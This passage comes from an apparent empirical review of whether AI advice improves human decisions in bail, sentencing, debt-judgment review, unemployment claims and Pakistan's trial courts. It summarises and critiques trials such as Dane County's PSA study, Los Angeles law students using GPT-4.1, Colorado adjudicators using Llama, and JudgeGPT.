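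The trial data are public, and the method works for any rule that can produce a recommendation from them. Researchers could therefore test a newer model on the same 1,891 people without running another trial, though they would need to check that the data were not used to train it. Testing whether that model helps a judge would require new hearings.

### Sentencing in Virginia and the judges who override well

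Sentencing is a harder test for a risk score, because a sentence depends on more than risk. In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk tool that recommends keeping some low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found that judges often overrode its advice. In their simulation, if judges had always followed the tool, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher.

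Lawmakers had wanted to reduce imprisonment among low-risk offenders, so this would have been roughly the trade-off they intended. The simulation is tentative, however, because Stevenson and Doleac assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, which may understate the increase in reoffending.

Age, marital status, employment and race all helped to predict when a judge would override the advice. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black defendants received longer ones. Some of the leniency may have been a deliberate choice about punishment. A judge might think a young offender deserves a second chance, even though youth adds points to a score like the PSA. The longer sentences for Black defendants are much harder to defend, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest the disparity may reflect bias.

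In Virginia, the advice also had less effect on sentences over time. A short trial could therefore overstate a tool's lasting influence.

A minority of bail judges override the algorithm well, and Angelova and colleagues examined why. They collected case-report details that the algorithm did not use, including homelessness, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation.

The researchers trained a model to predict each judge's decisions, then gave it these extra details. Its predictions improved for the judges who beat the algorithm but got worse for the others. The successful judges seem to have used the details fairly consistently. They were stricter when there were aggravating circumstances and less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult.

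If the successful judges' advantage comes from facts in the case reports, a better algorithm could use those facts too, and judges would then have less reason to override it. Alternatively, a court could keep the algorithm as it is and teach the less successful judges which details matter. The study cannot show which would work better.

### Laboratory experiments and before-and-after studies

In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), people predicted whether defendants would reoffend or miss court, with or without an algorithm's advice. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, those with advice predicted more accurately than those without it, but still significantly less accurately than the algorithm. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern, augmentation without synergy, on average across many other tasks.

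The laboratory result is more favorable to AI advice than the Dane County trial, and there are several possible reasons. Laboratory participants usually see a short list of relevant facts, so they have little information that the algorithm lacks. They only have to predict, whereas a judge must also weigh liberty against safety. Most are members of the public, who may have more to learn from a risk score than a judge who sets bail every day. These experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much AI advice helps in court.

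People in laboratory studies do not follow advice very closely either. In a similar experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

Feedback seems to improve people's unaided predictions a lot. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that people did fairly well against an algorithm in a study by Dressel and Farid (2018), where participants learned immediately whether each prediction was right. In studies without immediate feedback, people did considerably worse. A bail judge rarely gets such feedback. If someone she releases misses court three months later, another judge may handle the case. She also never learns whether a person she jailed would have been harmless. A court could probably improve its judges' predictions a little by reporting outcomes to them, with or without an algorithm.

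The remaining evidence comes mostly from comparing courts before and after they adopted a risk tool. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 observational studies and found lower rates of both incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and reoffending (odds ratio 0.85) after adoption. These odds ratios would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39% and a reoffending rate of 30% to about 27%.

These would be valuable improvements if the tools caused them. But Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias and rated the overall evidence as weak. A county that adopts a risk score may also be trying to jail fewer people in other ways, such as hiring more pretrial staff or discouraging cash bail for minor charges. Researchers who compare outcomes before and after adoption can easily mistake the effects of those changes for the effect of the score. Dane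 County's random assignment avoided this problem, and the benefit did not appear there. That is some reason to doubt the pooled result, though the scores may still have caused some of the improvement in other counties.

### Who bears the errors

A risk score can improve decisions on average while making them worse for one group. In Dane County, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) alone had a significantly higher overall error rate than the judge for non-white people, mainly because it more often recommended unnecessary bail. The comparison was inconclusive for white people and for women. Showing the PSA to the judge did not significantly change her errors for any of these groups.

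Some inequality can arise even if a score predicts equally well for everyone. In the following invented example, a tool flags people as high risk in two groups of 100.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged | 50 | 25 |
| Flagged and would reoffend | 30 | 15 |
| Flagged and would not reoffend | 20 | 10 |

In both groups, 60% of the people the tool flags would reoffend, and the tool catches 75% of future offenders. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 60 people in group A who would not reoffend, or 33%, compared with 10 of 80 in group B, or 12.5%. When groups reoffend at different rates, no realistic tool can make all of these measures equal, so a court has to decide which kind of equality it cares about most. The recorded reoffending rates may also be misleading if the police watch one group more closely.

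The way judges respond to risk scores is another source of inequality. In Green and Chen's experiment, advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on people's predictions for high-risk defendants differed by race. Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that risk tools had increased racial or ethnic disparities in practice. However, they considered few of the studies to be of high quality, so it is too early to rule out that risk scores generally worsen racial disparities in court.

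### What the null result means for stronger AI

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and they see no sign that judges use them as a substitute for thinking. The second conclusion seems a little too confident. Frequent overrides show that judges do not accept every recommendation, but over-reliance means accepting wrong advice in cases they would have decided correctly alone. A judge could override a quarter of all recommendations and still over-rely on the tool in some of the others. The Dane County estimates are compatible with no over-reliance or a modest amount.

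The PSA may have failed to help because most of its facts come from the criminal record, which the judge could consider anyway, so the overlap Amin and colleagues describe was probably high. A more powerful model given the same nine facts would have the same problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that machine learning has not consistently beaten older methods at predicting crime, possibly because the usual inputs are too few and simple to contain complicated patterns.

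A language model that reads the whole file might predict better and, unlike a points tally, could cite the sentence behind a prediction. But the judge can read some of the same documents, so better predictions might not give her much new information. The null result for the PSA is therefore strong evidence that a slightly better points tally would not help much, but weak evidence about an assistant that finds something important deep in the file.

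A stronger system would also have to change more decisions. Suppose that advice changes a share s of yes-or-no decisions, and that a share p of those changes are improvements. The error rate then falls by

s(2p − 1).

In Dane County, the judge's agreement with the PSA rose by 5.6 percentage points. If the PSA never led her away from its recommendation, it changed 5.6% of her decisions. With that much influence, even perfect advice could have prevented at most 5.6 errors per 100 cases. If 70% of the changes had been improvements and the rest errors, the net reduction would have been about 2.2 errors per 100 cases.

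A gain of that size would be worth having in a busy court, but the trial could easily have missed it. Its estimate for all errors had a standard error of 3.6 points. A trial with the same design would need nearly 40,000 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 2.2 points, and the full Dane County trial has about 4,700. Future trials could detect smaller gains with the same number of cases by concentrating on those where the advice is likely to change the decision.

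Judges might follow more accurate advice more often, but only if they can tell that it is accurate. This is difficult with a bail prediction, because nobody at the hearing can check whether the person will come back to court. An official can much more easily check advice about a document missing from a debt file.

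## Whether language models improve the review of individual claims

Two trials published in 2026 tested language model assistants on claims that officials process in large numbers. Law students who checked Los Angeles debt cases with an assistant were faster and more accurate than students without one. Colorado officials who worked on unemployment claims liked their assistant, but it did not make their work faster or better. Both trials also compared the people with the AI alone, at least in part.

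### Errors in judgments the court had already granted

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends its staff up to 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases each year. An attorney who has four minutes per case and more than a dozen requirements to check has less than 20 seconds per requirement. To find out how many faulty cases pass review, Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which debt buyers (companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders) had won default judgments.

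In 4% of the cases they found a defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a lawsuit filed too late. In 10%, the amounts in the complaint and in the later request for judgment did not match, and the court should have awarded less. In 32%, the company should have had to correct its papers first, for example because no sworn evidence supported the address it gave for the debtor.

If the 4% rate held for all 30,000 requests, the court would be granting about 1,200 judgments a year that it should refuse. The figure is rough because 4% of 188 is only seven or eight cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%. The audit also covered only debt buyers. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues), an earlier version of the paper, reported that of 100 cases, four had defects that should have prevented judgment,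 four called for a smaller award and 37 needed corrections.

The court seems to approve nearly every request. About half of the 188 cases were requests sampled at random, regardless of whether the court had granted them. The court had granted all of these, including six with defects that should have prevented judgment.

### How the assistant checks a file

The Los Angeles assistant first converts the scanned documents into text and stores them page by page. It splits each legal requirement into smaller questions, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment. For each question, a search retrieves the 4 or 10 pages that seem most relevant, and GPT-4.1 picks out the quotes and tables that bear on the answer. Ordinary matching software then searches the original file for each quote and discards any it cannot find. GPT-4.1 uses the remaining quotes to write a short explanation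 and recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied". The whole requirement fails if any of its smaller questions fails.

The matching step proves that a quote is in the file, but not that it supports the conclusion. If a file contained statements from two accounts, the assistant could quote a real payment date from the wrong one. A reviewer who opens the highlighted page has a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

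The search can also miss the right page. The assistant will then probably report that the evidence is missing, and a person has to look for it. This error is fairly safe because it wastes time but does not let a faulty case through.

Worledge and colleagues also tested whether the assistant's accuracy depended on the defendant's apparent race or gender. They ran each of 155 cases eight times, changing the defendant's name to ones that people associate with different races and genders. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. The test involved only the AI, so people using its advice might still treat some defendants differently.

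### Law students with and without the assistant

Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students for the trial and gave them 80 minutes of training designed with one of the court's attorneys. They randomly split the students into two groups in separate rooms. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Both groups had the same files and the same list of requirements, but only one group saw the assistant's recommendations and quotes.

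The students with the assistant were more accurate by 5.3 percentage points on the average requirement, at about 94% compared with 88%. They also took 25.9% less time, or about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. Both differences were statistically significant. (The paper's headline figure of 6.0% is the same accuracy gain expressed as a share of the unaided students' accuracy.)

The table shows accuracy by requirement. The last column shows the accuracy a clerk would have achieved by approving every case, based on the number of real defects in the cases.

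| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI | Approving every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 84% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 91% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 97% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
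| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 91% |

The trial provides good evidence of augmentation but much weaker evidence of synergy. Students with the assistant did better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three points, and they did worse at judging whether the amount requested matched the complaint. Across all seven requirements, they made roughly 14 fewer errors than the AI in more than 1,400 judgments, but the difference was not statistically significant.

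As in the invented bail example, accuracy alone can be misleading. The clerk who approved everything would have caught no defects but still averaged about 94% accuracy, the same as the students with the assistant and better than the students alone.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from a drop in false alarms, in which a student rejected a requirement that the file satisfied. The published rates imply that the unaided students raised about 144 false alarms and the assisted students about 76. They also imply that, of the 89 defects in the cases each group reviewed, the unaided students caught about 67 and the assisted students about 75.

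A missed defect can lead a court to take money from someone's wages for a debt too old to enforce. A false alarm usually means that a company has to correct or resubmit papers that were fine, and that the court has to read them again. The assisted students made fewer errors of both kinds, so they did better overall no matter how a court weighs the two.

The results for individual requirements are less consistent. For the amount requested, assisted students caught 17 of 18 defects and unaided students caught 11, but accuracy barely changed because assisted students also raised a few more false alarms. This is the only requirement on which students with AI scored below the AI alone, yet it may be where the assistant helped debtors most, since these defects lead to inflated judgments. Assisted students caught 9 of the 11 most serious defects, one more than unaided students.

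The comparison uses 204 case reviews from each group, but at 12 cases per student, these came from only about 17 students per group. The significance tests seem to treat the reviews as independent, although one unusually careful student could account for 12 of them. The gain is probably real, because it is large and appears on nearly every requirement, but the very small p-values overstate how certain it is.

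A court also needs to know how much of the improvement it could get without AI. The unaided students caught 73% of the most serious defects, while the court had rejected none of the requests in the sample. The students had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist, which is not part of the court's standard procedure. Perhaps the court could catch many of these defects by giving its attorneys the same checklist on paper. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court, which could test this if some attorneys received only the checklist.

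The longer study would also test the assistant with the court's attorneys, who have often reviewed hundreds of cases and so might catch more of the AI's mistakes than the students did. But they might instead stop checking after a few months of mostly correct recommendations. The students caught most of the mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students got right.

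### Drafting questions for unemployment claims

The Colorado trial concerned an earlier stage of a decision. To get unemployment benefits, a person generally must have lost their job through no fault of their own. If someone quit, an adjudicator has to find out why, and the worker and the employer may give different accounts. The adjudicator can send either of them written questions, but the answers can take weeks. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, describe an assistant they built with the state's labor department to help write these questions. It does not recommend who should receive benefits.

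The assistant uses two language models, both small versions of Llama 3. One reads the claim and suggests topics to ask about, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator picks topics and can add instructions. The other model then drafts questions for her to edit. Magesh and colleagues trained the drafting model on 46,000 examples based on questions from some of the state's most experienced adjudicators. They could not use the leading commercial models because the claims data had to stay inside the state's secure system.

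Eight adjudicators tested the assistant on 200 old claims in which the worker had quit. Each adjudicator handled about ten claims a week, alternating between weeks with the assistant and weeks without it. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the assistant and two without. This crossover design allowed each adjudicator's work with the assistant to be compared with their own work without it. Adjudicators vary so much that a trial with two separate groups would have needed many more of them.

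Six people from the department's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing how either was produced. Some pairs included a draft by the AI alone or the questions the department had originally sent.

| Drafts compared | What the reviewers preferred | Number of comparisons | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with AI and adjudicator alone | No clear preference | 750 | 0.37 |
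| Adjudicator with AI and AI alone | Adjudicator with AI | 202 | below 0.001 |
| AI alone and the original questions | AI alone in 54%, original in 31% | 90 | 0.1 |
| Adjudicator alone and the original questions | Adjudicator alone in 56%, original in 26% | 105 | 0.001 |

The reviewers also preferred the unaided adjudicators' drafts to the AI's own. Adjudicators therefore did about equally well with and without the AI, and better in both cases than the AI alone. The assistant did not save time either. Adjudicators were on average four seconds faster with it, which could easily be chance. They asked slightly more questions with it (4.3 instead of 3.8) but were no more likely to send any.

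All eight adjudicators still called the system useful, six said they would use it regularly, and half thought it saved them time. An agency that had relied only on its staff's opinions would probably have bought it.

Comparing the AI with past practice would have been just as misleading, because unaided adjudicators in the trial beat the original questions by a similar margin. Conditions in the trial were therefore enough to produce better questions without AI. Magesh and colleagues also write that the model "significantly outperformed" the original questions, but with a p-value of 0.1 and only 90 comparisons, "tended to outperform" would be more accurate.

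Magesh and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. The eight adjudicators may have been more skilled than the people who first handled the claims. They had no backlog to clear, and the trial software put the relevant information in one place. They may also have taken more care because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect).

Editing took up much of the time the assistant was expected to save. The adjudicators used only 22% of the AI's drafts unchanged, although they almost never discarded one and started again. On simple claims, the assistant helped them confirm quickly that there was little to ask. On complicated claims, they used the time saved on writing to focus the draft on what mattered.

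The adjudicators' edits improved the drafts, since the reviewers preferred the edited versions to the AI's own. Magesh and colleagues take this as a sign that the adjudicators were not relying on the AI too much. It is good evidence but not proof, because an adjudicator might improve every question the AI drafted and still miss one she would have thought of if she had started from a blank page.

### Whether the assistant made adjudicators more alike

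A tool that helps weaker adjudicators catch up with stronger ones makes decisions more consistent, even if average quality stays the same. Magesh and colleagues report some evidence that their tool did this, but it comes from only two people.

In a survey after using the assistant, two adjudicators said it often helped them find topics they would have missed, and five others said it sometimes or rarely did. When the two worked unaided, the reviewers clearly preferred other adjudicators' drafts to theirs. This gap disappeared when they had the assistant. They asked 1.1 more questions on average, and in 96 comparisons the reviewers strongly preferred the two adjudicators' AI-assisted drafts to drafts by adjudicators working alone.

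We can learn something about these two people from ninety-six comparisons, but very little about adjudicators in general. Magesh and colleagues also grouped people by answers they gave after using the tool. People who benefited from it are more likely to say so, which means the group that reported a benefit will show one. If the tool had happened to help two strong adjudicators, the same method might have shown a widening gap.

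Magesh and colleagues suggest that the assistant may be most useful to less experienced staff. This is plausible, but they did not divide the adjudicators by experience, and all eight were relatively experienced. A better test would follow new employees during their first months, with some randomly assigned to work without the assistant. If quality varied less among those who had it, the case that the assistant improves consistency would be much stronger.

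### Why the results differ

The Los Angeles assistant gives answers that people can check quickly. Finding the date of the last payment may take a search through dozens of pages, but confirming it takes one look at a highlighted sentence. The verification time v, which determines whether AI saves time, was therefore small compared with the time for the unaided search. The assisted students saved 34% of their time on this requirement, but only 7% on the debtor's agreement to the debt, where they already knew which part of the file to open.

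In Colorado, highlighting a sentence can't prove that a question is worth asking. An adjudicator has to understand the claim before she can tell whether a draft covers the right issues. Once she understands it, writing four questions doesn't take long, and many of Colorado's adjudicators already keep banks of standard questions to copy from.

Compared with the people it advised, the AI was also stronger in Los Angeles than in Colorado. In Los Angeles, GPT-4.1 was more accurate on every requirement than the unaided students, who were new to the work. In Colorado, a much smaller model advised experienced officials whose own drafts were better than the model's. People can gain from a weaker adviser if it detects things they miss, as they did when classifying birds, but four of the eight adjudicators said that the model rarely suggested a topic they would have missed.

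Time pressure may have mattered too. The students had a ten-minute limit, while the adjudicators worked without their usual backlog. Magesh and colleagues think the Colorado assistant would be more useful in a crisis like the COVID-19 pandemic, when claims surge and agencies hire many inexperienced people. They may be right, but adjudicators in a hurry would also have less time to edit the drafts, which were worse before editing.

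The trials also measured different things. In Los Angeles, the researchers counted errors against an answer key. In Colorado, the reviewers said which set of questions they would rather send, and nobody followed the claims to a decision. The Colorado trial therefore cannot show whether a slightly better question changed a ruling on benefits, or whether a missing one led to a wrong denial. It tested part of the fact-finding, not whether AI helps people decide claims.

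The two trials differ in all these ways at once, so they cannot show which difference mattered most. Experiments that gave the same people the same AI for several tasks are more helpful, and most have included law students.

### How the benefit varies with the legal task

In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave 59 law students four assignments in the summer of 2023. Each student did two with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and two without AI. The researchers graded the work without knowing which assignments were done with GPT-4, on a scale where 4.0 is the top grade.

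| Task | Grade without AI | Grade with AI | Time saved with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | 32% |
| Draft a complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | 24% |
| Write a section of an employee handbook | 3.20 | 3.26 | 21% |
| Write a legal memo for a client | 2.92 | 2.85 | 12% |

Only the contracts improved by a statistically significant amount, about two thirds of the step from a B to a B+. The time savings were significant for every task. GPT-4 helped least on the memo, which is the task closest to a judge's work because the students had to read four earlier cases and apply them to a new problem. The model was the same for every task and the students came from the same pool, so the task itself seems to have a large effect.

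GPT-4 helped most on the contract and the complaint, where weaker students gained much more than stronger ones. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) had reported something similar for law school exams. GPT-4 improved scores on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays, and its effect depended heavily on the student's initial ability. These results make the narrowing of gaps in Colorado a little more believable, although they come from students doing a different kind of work.

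Before seeing their grades, the students in Choi and colleagues' study ranked the four tasks by how useful the AI was, and their ranking matched the order of their grade improvements. Colorado's adjudicators, by contrast, disagreed about whether their assistant saved time, and on average it did not. So users' impressions may be a fair guide to which task to try AI on first, but they are a poor substitute for measuring whether it works.

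The form of the help also matters. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, in which 206 law students read three legal complaints and answered questions about them. The students saw a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the text, both, or neither. Highlighting alone cut the average time by 30%, from about 22 minutes to 16. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group.

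The summary did not save any time. Students who had both the summary and the highlighting were slower than those who had the highlighting alone, possibly because a summary has to be read and then checked against the document, while highlighting directs the reader to the document itself. The Los Angeles assistant also sends its users to the source, and it saved a similar amount of time.

Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints for which two attorneys had judged the AI's summary good enough to publish. Their experiment therefore shows how people work with an AI when its output is good, but reveals little about what happens when it highlights the wrong passage or misunderstands the case.

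### Results with newer models

Later experiments have found larger gains in quality. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two tools from 2024 with upper-level law students. The tools were o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal tool that uses retrieval-augmented generation. The 127 students came from two universities, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*.

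Both o1-preview and Vincent AI significantly improved the quality of the students' work, which GPT-4 had mostly failed to do. They also raised productivity in five of six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. The students did especially well with AI on complex tasks such as analyzing a complaint or writing a persuasive letter, which weakens the idea that language models can help only with simple legal work. The students' analysis was deeper with o1-preview, while Vincent AI did not increase the number of invented sources. The poor results for the client memo in 2023 may have been partly due to the model used.

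Another experiment, by Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz (2026), examined how using AI affects people's own reasoning. In a series of connected tasks, about 100 law students summarised the law from a set of materials, answered multiple-choice questions, wrote a memo applying the law to a client's problem and then revised the memo. One group had AI for the summary and the revision, and the other only for the revision, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Neither group had it for the multiple-choice questions or for writing the memo. The AI was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Midwest Frontier AI.

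Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that AI made the summaries 50% to 70% better. The students who had used it also did better on the legal analysis that followed, when they no longer had it. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that AI will stop people from thinking for themselves, but the students may have written better memos only because they started from a better account of the law, wherever it came from. The result also covers only a few hours of work, so it doesn't show the effects of depending on a tool for years.

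When students used AI to revise their drafts, those with weak drafts often improved them, but some with strong drafts made them worse. Some suggest that a judge can safely use AI to review her reasoning once she has finished it, but this result suggests that she could make it worse too. The risk is probably lower if she asks only for inconsistencies, as Birss does, than if she accepts rewritten paragraphs.

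The decline may also be partly regression to the mean. A memo that gets an unusually high grade has often had some luck with the grader, so its next grade will tend to be lower even if the quality hasn't changed. Unusually low grades will tend to rise for the same reason. Every student had AI for the revision, and without a group revising by hand, we can't tell how much of the change the AI caused.

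AI working alone has also improved. In a study reported by Stanford University (2026), law professors wrote and answered 40 questions that students might ask about contract law, then rated answers from other professors and from AI without knowing which were which. The AI systems did about as well as the best professor. The questions were about legal concepts, with no disputed facts and no file to search, so the result does not carry over directly to debt or unemployment claims. It does suggest that GPT-4.1 and a small version of Llama 3 are poor guides to what current systems could do with such claims.

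A stronger model would probably affect the two offices differently. In Colorado, the AI's drafts were worse than the adjudicators' own, so better drafts could reduce editing and produce the gains that did not appear in the trial. In Los Angeles, the AI alone was already right about 93% of the time, and the students improved on it by about one percentage point. A stronger model would leave them fewer errors to correct.

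## What an AI assistant changed in Pakistan's trial courts

The Los Angeles and Colorado trials used old claims, so no real decision depended on their results. In Pakistan, judges used an AI assistant on their current cases. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports that districts with more trained users resolved more cases, with no sign that decisions got worse. There is good evidence that training made judges use the assistant more. The increase in resolved cases is much less certain than the published figures suggest, and the trial did not directly measure whether the decisions were right.

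### The courts and the assistant

In 2024 Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases, 82% of them in trial courts. It has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Judges in the study reported an average of 566 pending cases each and 122 decided in the previous month. One participant said their list had not fallen below 1,000 cases in more than a decade, according to Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum magazine article.

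Some judges had already tried commercial chatbots. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI integration in Pakistan’s criminal justice system* (2026) mentions informal use of ChatGPT in lower courts, including in a juvenile's bail case in 2023. But Mehmood told IEEE Spectrum that these chatbots often invented Pakistani case law. He and his colleagues therefore worked with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges, to build an assistant called JudgeGPT.

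JudgeGPT uses retrieval-augmented generation with OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. Its collection contains 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes, split into passages of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). When a judge asks a question, the system chooses search terms and retrieves the ten best-matching passages. The model then writes an answer with footnotes that link to the sources. It has hidden instructions to cite only retrieved cases. Because the search ranks passages by keywords, it can miss a relevant precedent that uses different words.

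### Three groups of judges

The trial enrolled 1,559 volunteers, about half of Pakistan's trial judges.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom over three weeks, with homework and a final project. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check the assistant's answers against the sources. The academy asked the researchers to assign most judges to this course because demand was high.

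The three groups combine judges from two separate random draws. The trial's design document, also called *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), explains that 979 judges signed up first. In February 2024 the researchers randomly chose 487 of them to start at once and 492 to wait until September. Another 580 judges signed up later, and in October the researchers randomly assigned 218 of them to targeted training, 180 to generic training and 182 to the control group. All the controls were therefore late volunteers, while most judges with targeted training had volunteered early. The early volunteers reported heavier workloads and more confidence in their legal research.

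In the full survey sample, judges with targeted training were 13 percentage points more likely than controls to say they often used generative AI. When Mehmood and colleagues compared only the late volunteers, the difference was 8 points. It was no longer statistically significant, partly because the sample was smaller.

By the follow-up survey, 55% of the judges in the control group said they used generative AI at least once or twice a week. The survey therefore compares judges who had JudgeGPT with judges who used whatever AI they could find, not with judges working without AI.

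### What training changed

Forty weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training had on average logged in nearly 60 times and sent more than 200 prompts, while judges with generic training had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50. Some of the early use was for the targeted course's assignments, which required AI, but the gap kept widening long after the three weeks of lectures.

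Use of JudgeGPT later fell. In March 2025, 692 people used it at least once, but in May 2026 only 234 of the 1,531 account holders did. The average active user also sent fewer prompts, down from 38 a month to 14. Some judges may have switched to newer chatbots, and others may have stopped finding the assistant useful.

The researchers had a language model sort the judges' conversations by task. On average, 40% of a judge's conversations contained general legal questions, such as whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family suit. Judges asked for improvements to existing text in about 17% of their conversations, new text in 15%, legal sources in 12%, and a summary or facts from a document in 4%. Conversations could fall into more than one category.

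Compared with generic training, targeted training shifted judges' use of the assistant from general legal questions towards improving and summarising text. The course had warned that language models are especially likely to invent answers to general legal questions. The change seems sensible, since a judge can check corrected text much faster than an answer about unfamiliar law. General legal questions were still the most common use.

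The participant who spoke to IEEE Spectrum said JudgeGPT can give the crux of a ten-page precedent in seconds. A judge would still have to read the ten pages to check the summary for omissions.

In about a fifth of the prompts, judges gave the AI a substantial part of their work, such as choosing the outcome or writing the reasons with little guidance. One judge asked whether the accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail. According to Telkom University, training reduced the share of such requests.

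Pakistan's Supreme Court has since set a limit on this kind of use. It heard a rent dispute in March 2025 and issued its judgment that April, according to CW Pakistan's *Supreme Court Urges Cautious Use of AI in Pakistan’s Judicial System* (2025), though Mehmood and colleagues date the judgment to 2024. In it, the court welcomed tools like JudgeGPT but told judges to verify the references. It also held that AI "is not, and must never become, a substitute for judicial decision-making", as quoted in The News' *AI mustn’t undermine judicial decision-making*. Malik's *SC seeks AI use to enhance efficiency* (2025) reports that the court recommended national guidelines on what judges may use AI for.

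A judge who asks JudgeGPT about bail and then makes up her own mind has arguably respected this limit, but the prompts alone cannot show whether she decided for herself. Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah, who wrote the judgment, had advised the researchers on developing and introducing JudgeGPT, so the judgment is not an independent endorsement of the tool.

### From trained judges to resolved cases

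Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district, not by judge. The researchers therefore had to turn the assignment of individual judges into a measure for each district:

exposure = judges who started targeted training in March 2024 ÷ all judges serving in the district in 2023.

They then compared how the number of resolved cases changed between 2021–2023 and 2024 in districts with more and less exposure. This difference-in-differences method removes lasting differences between districts, along with any national change that added the same number of cases everywhere. The result was

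extra cases per year = 9,239 × exposure.

For a district at the median exposure of 0.20, this is 1,848 extra cases, or 6.3% of the average district's 29,201. A district at the 25th percentile, with an exposure of about 0.067, would gain 616 cases.

To test this result, Mehmood and colleagues randomly reshuffled the treatment 1,000 times and rarely got an estimate as large as the real one. The effect also stayed positive whichever region they left out, and differences between districts before 2024 were small. Judges with the assistant did not report longer hours or a heavier workload, so the increase does not seem to come from extra effort. David Autor, an MIT economist who was not involved, told IEEE Spectrum that the gain was credible but not overwhelming.

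### Reasons to doubt the 6.3% figure

The effect looks modest at the district level, but it implies a very large gain for each trained judge. In a district with 20 judges and an exposure of 0.20, four judges have the training. If they account for all 1,848 extra cases, each resolves 462 more a year, about a third more than before. But judges with targeted training sent only a little over 200 prompts each in their first 40 weeks, so each prompt would have to produce about two extra resolved cases. An effect of this size is hard to believe, even though one good answer can help with several similar cases and the course may have taught habits that save time without the assistant.

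The exposure measure also seems to have a problem. Exposure is a share, so it cannot be greater than 1, but in the paper's summary table it has a mean of 1.68 and a maximum of 48. A value of 48 could arise if, for example, a district had 48 trained judges and the data wrongly listed only one judge as serving there.

The impossible values are probably more than a misprint, because the published standard error suggests that the regression included them. The standard deviation of exposure is 0.20 in the text and 4.9 in the table. With the smaller value, a rough calculation from the model's published fit gives a standard error of about 9,000, which would make the estimate of 9,239 indistinguishable from chance. The published standard error is 600, much closer to what the larger value would produce. If the regression did include the impossible values, a few districts could be responsible for most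 of the estimate.

Two of the paper's other analyses are less sensitive to extreme values. One simply compares districts above and below the median exposure, and it also finds more resolved cases in the more exposed districts in 2024. The other uses the logarithm of the number of trained judges. Its estimate is also positive, but with the full set of controls it just misses significance at the 5% level. Together they make some increase plausible, but they do not support 6.3% as a precise figure.

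Even with correct data, exposure was only partly random. The researchers randomly chose which volunteers started first, but not how many judges in each district volunteered. Districts with many volunteers might have had more energetic court leaders who were also reducing delays in other ways. The 492 judges who waited until September offer a good test of this. If districts with many waiting judges also resolved more cases in early 2024, the cause would be something other than JudgeGPT. Annual statistics would make this test slightly less precise, because the waiting judges got access before the year ended.

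The trial also coincided with a national surge in resolved cases, from 3.3 million in 2023 to nearly 5.0 million in 2024, a far larger increase than 487 judges with a chatbot could have produced. The method removes the effect of this surge only if it added about the same number of cases in every district. A 50% rise adds 10,000 cases in a district that used to resolve 20,000, but only 2,500 in one that used to resolve 5,000. The researchers found no significant link between exposure and a district's size before the trial, which is reassuring, but analyzing percentage growth would address the problem more directly.

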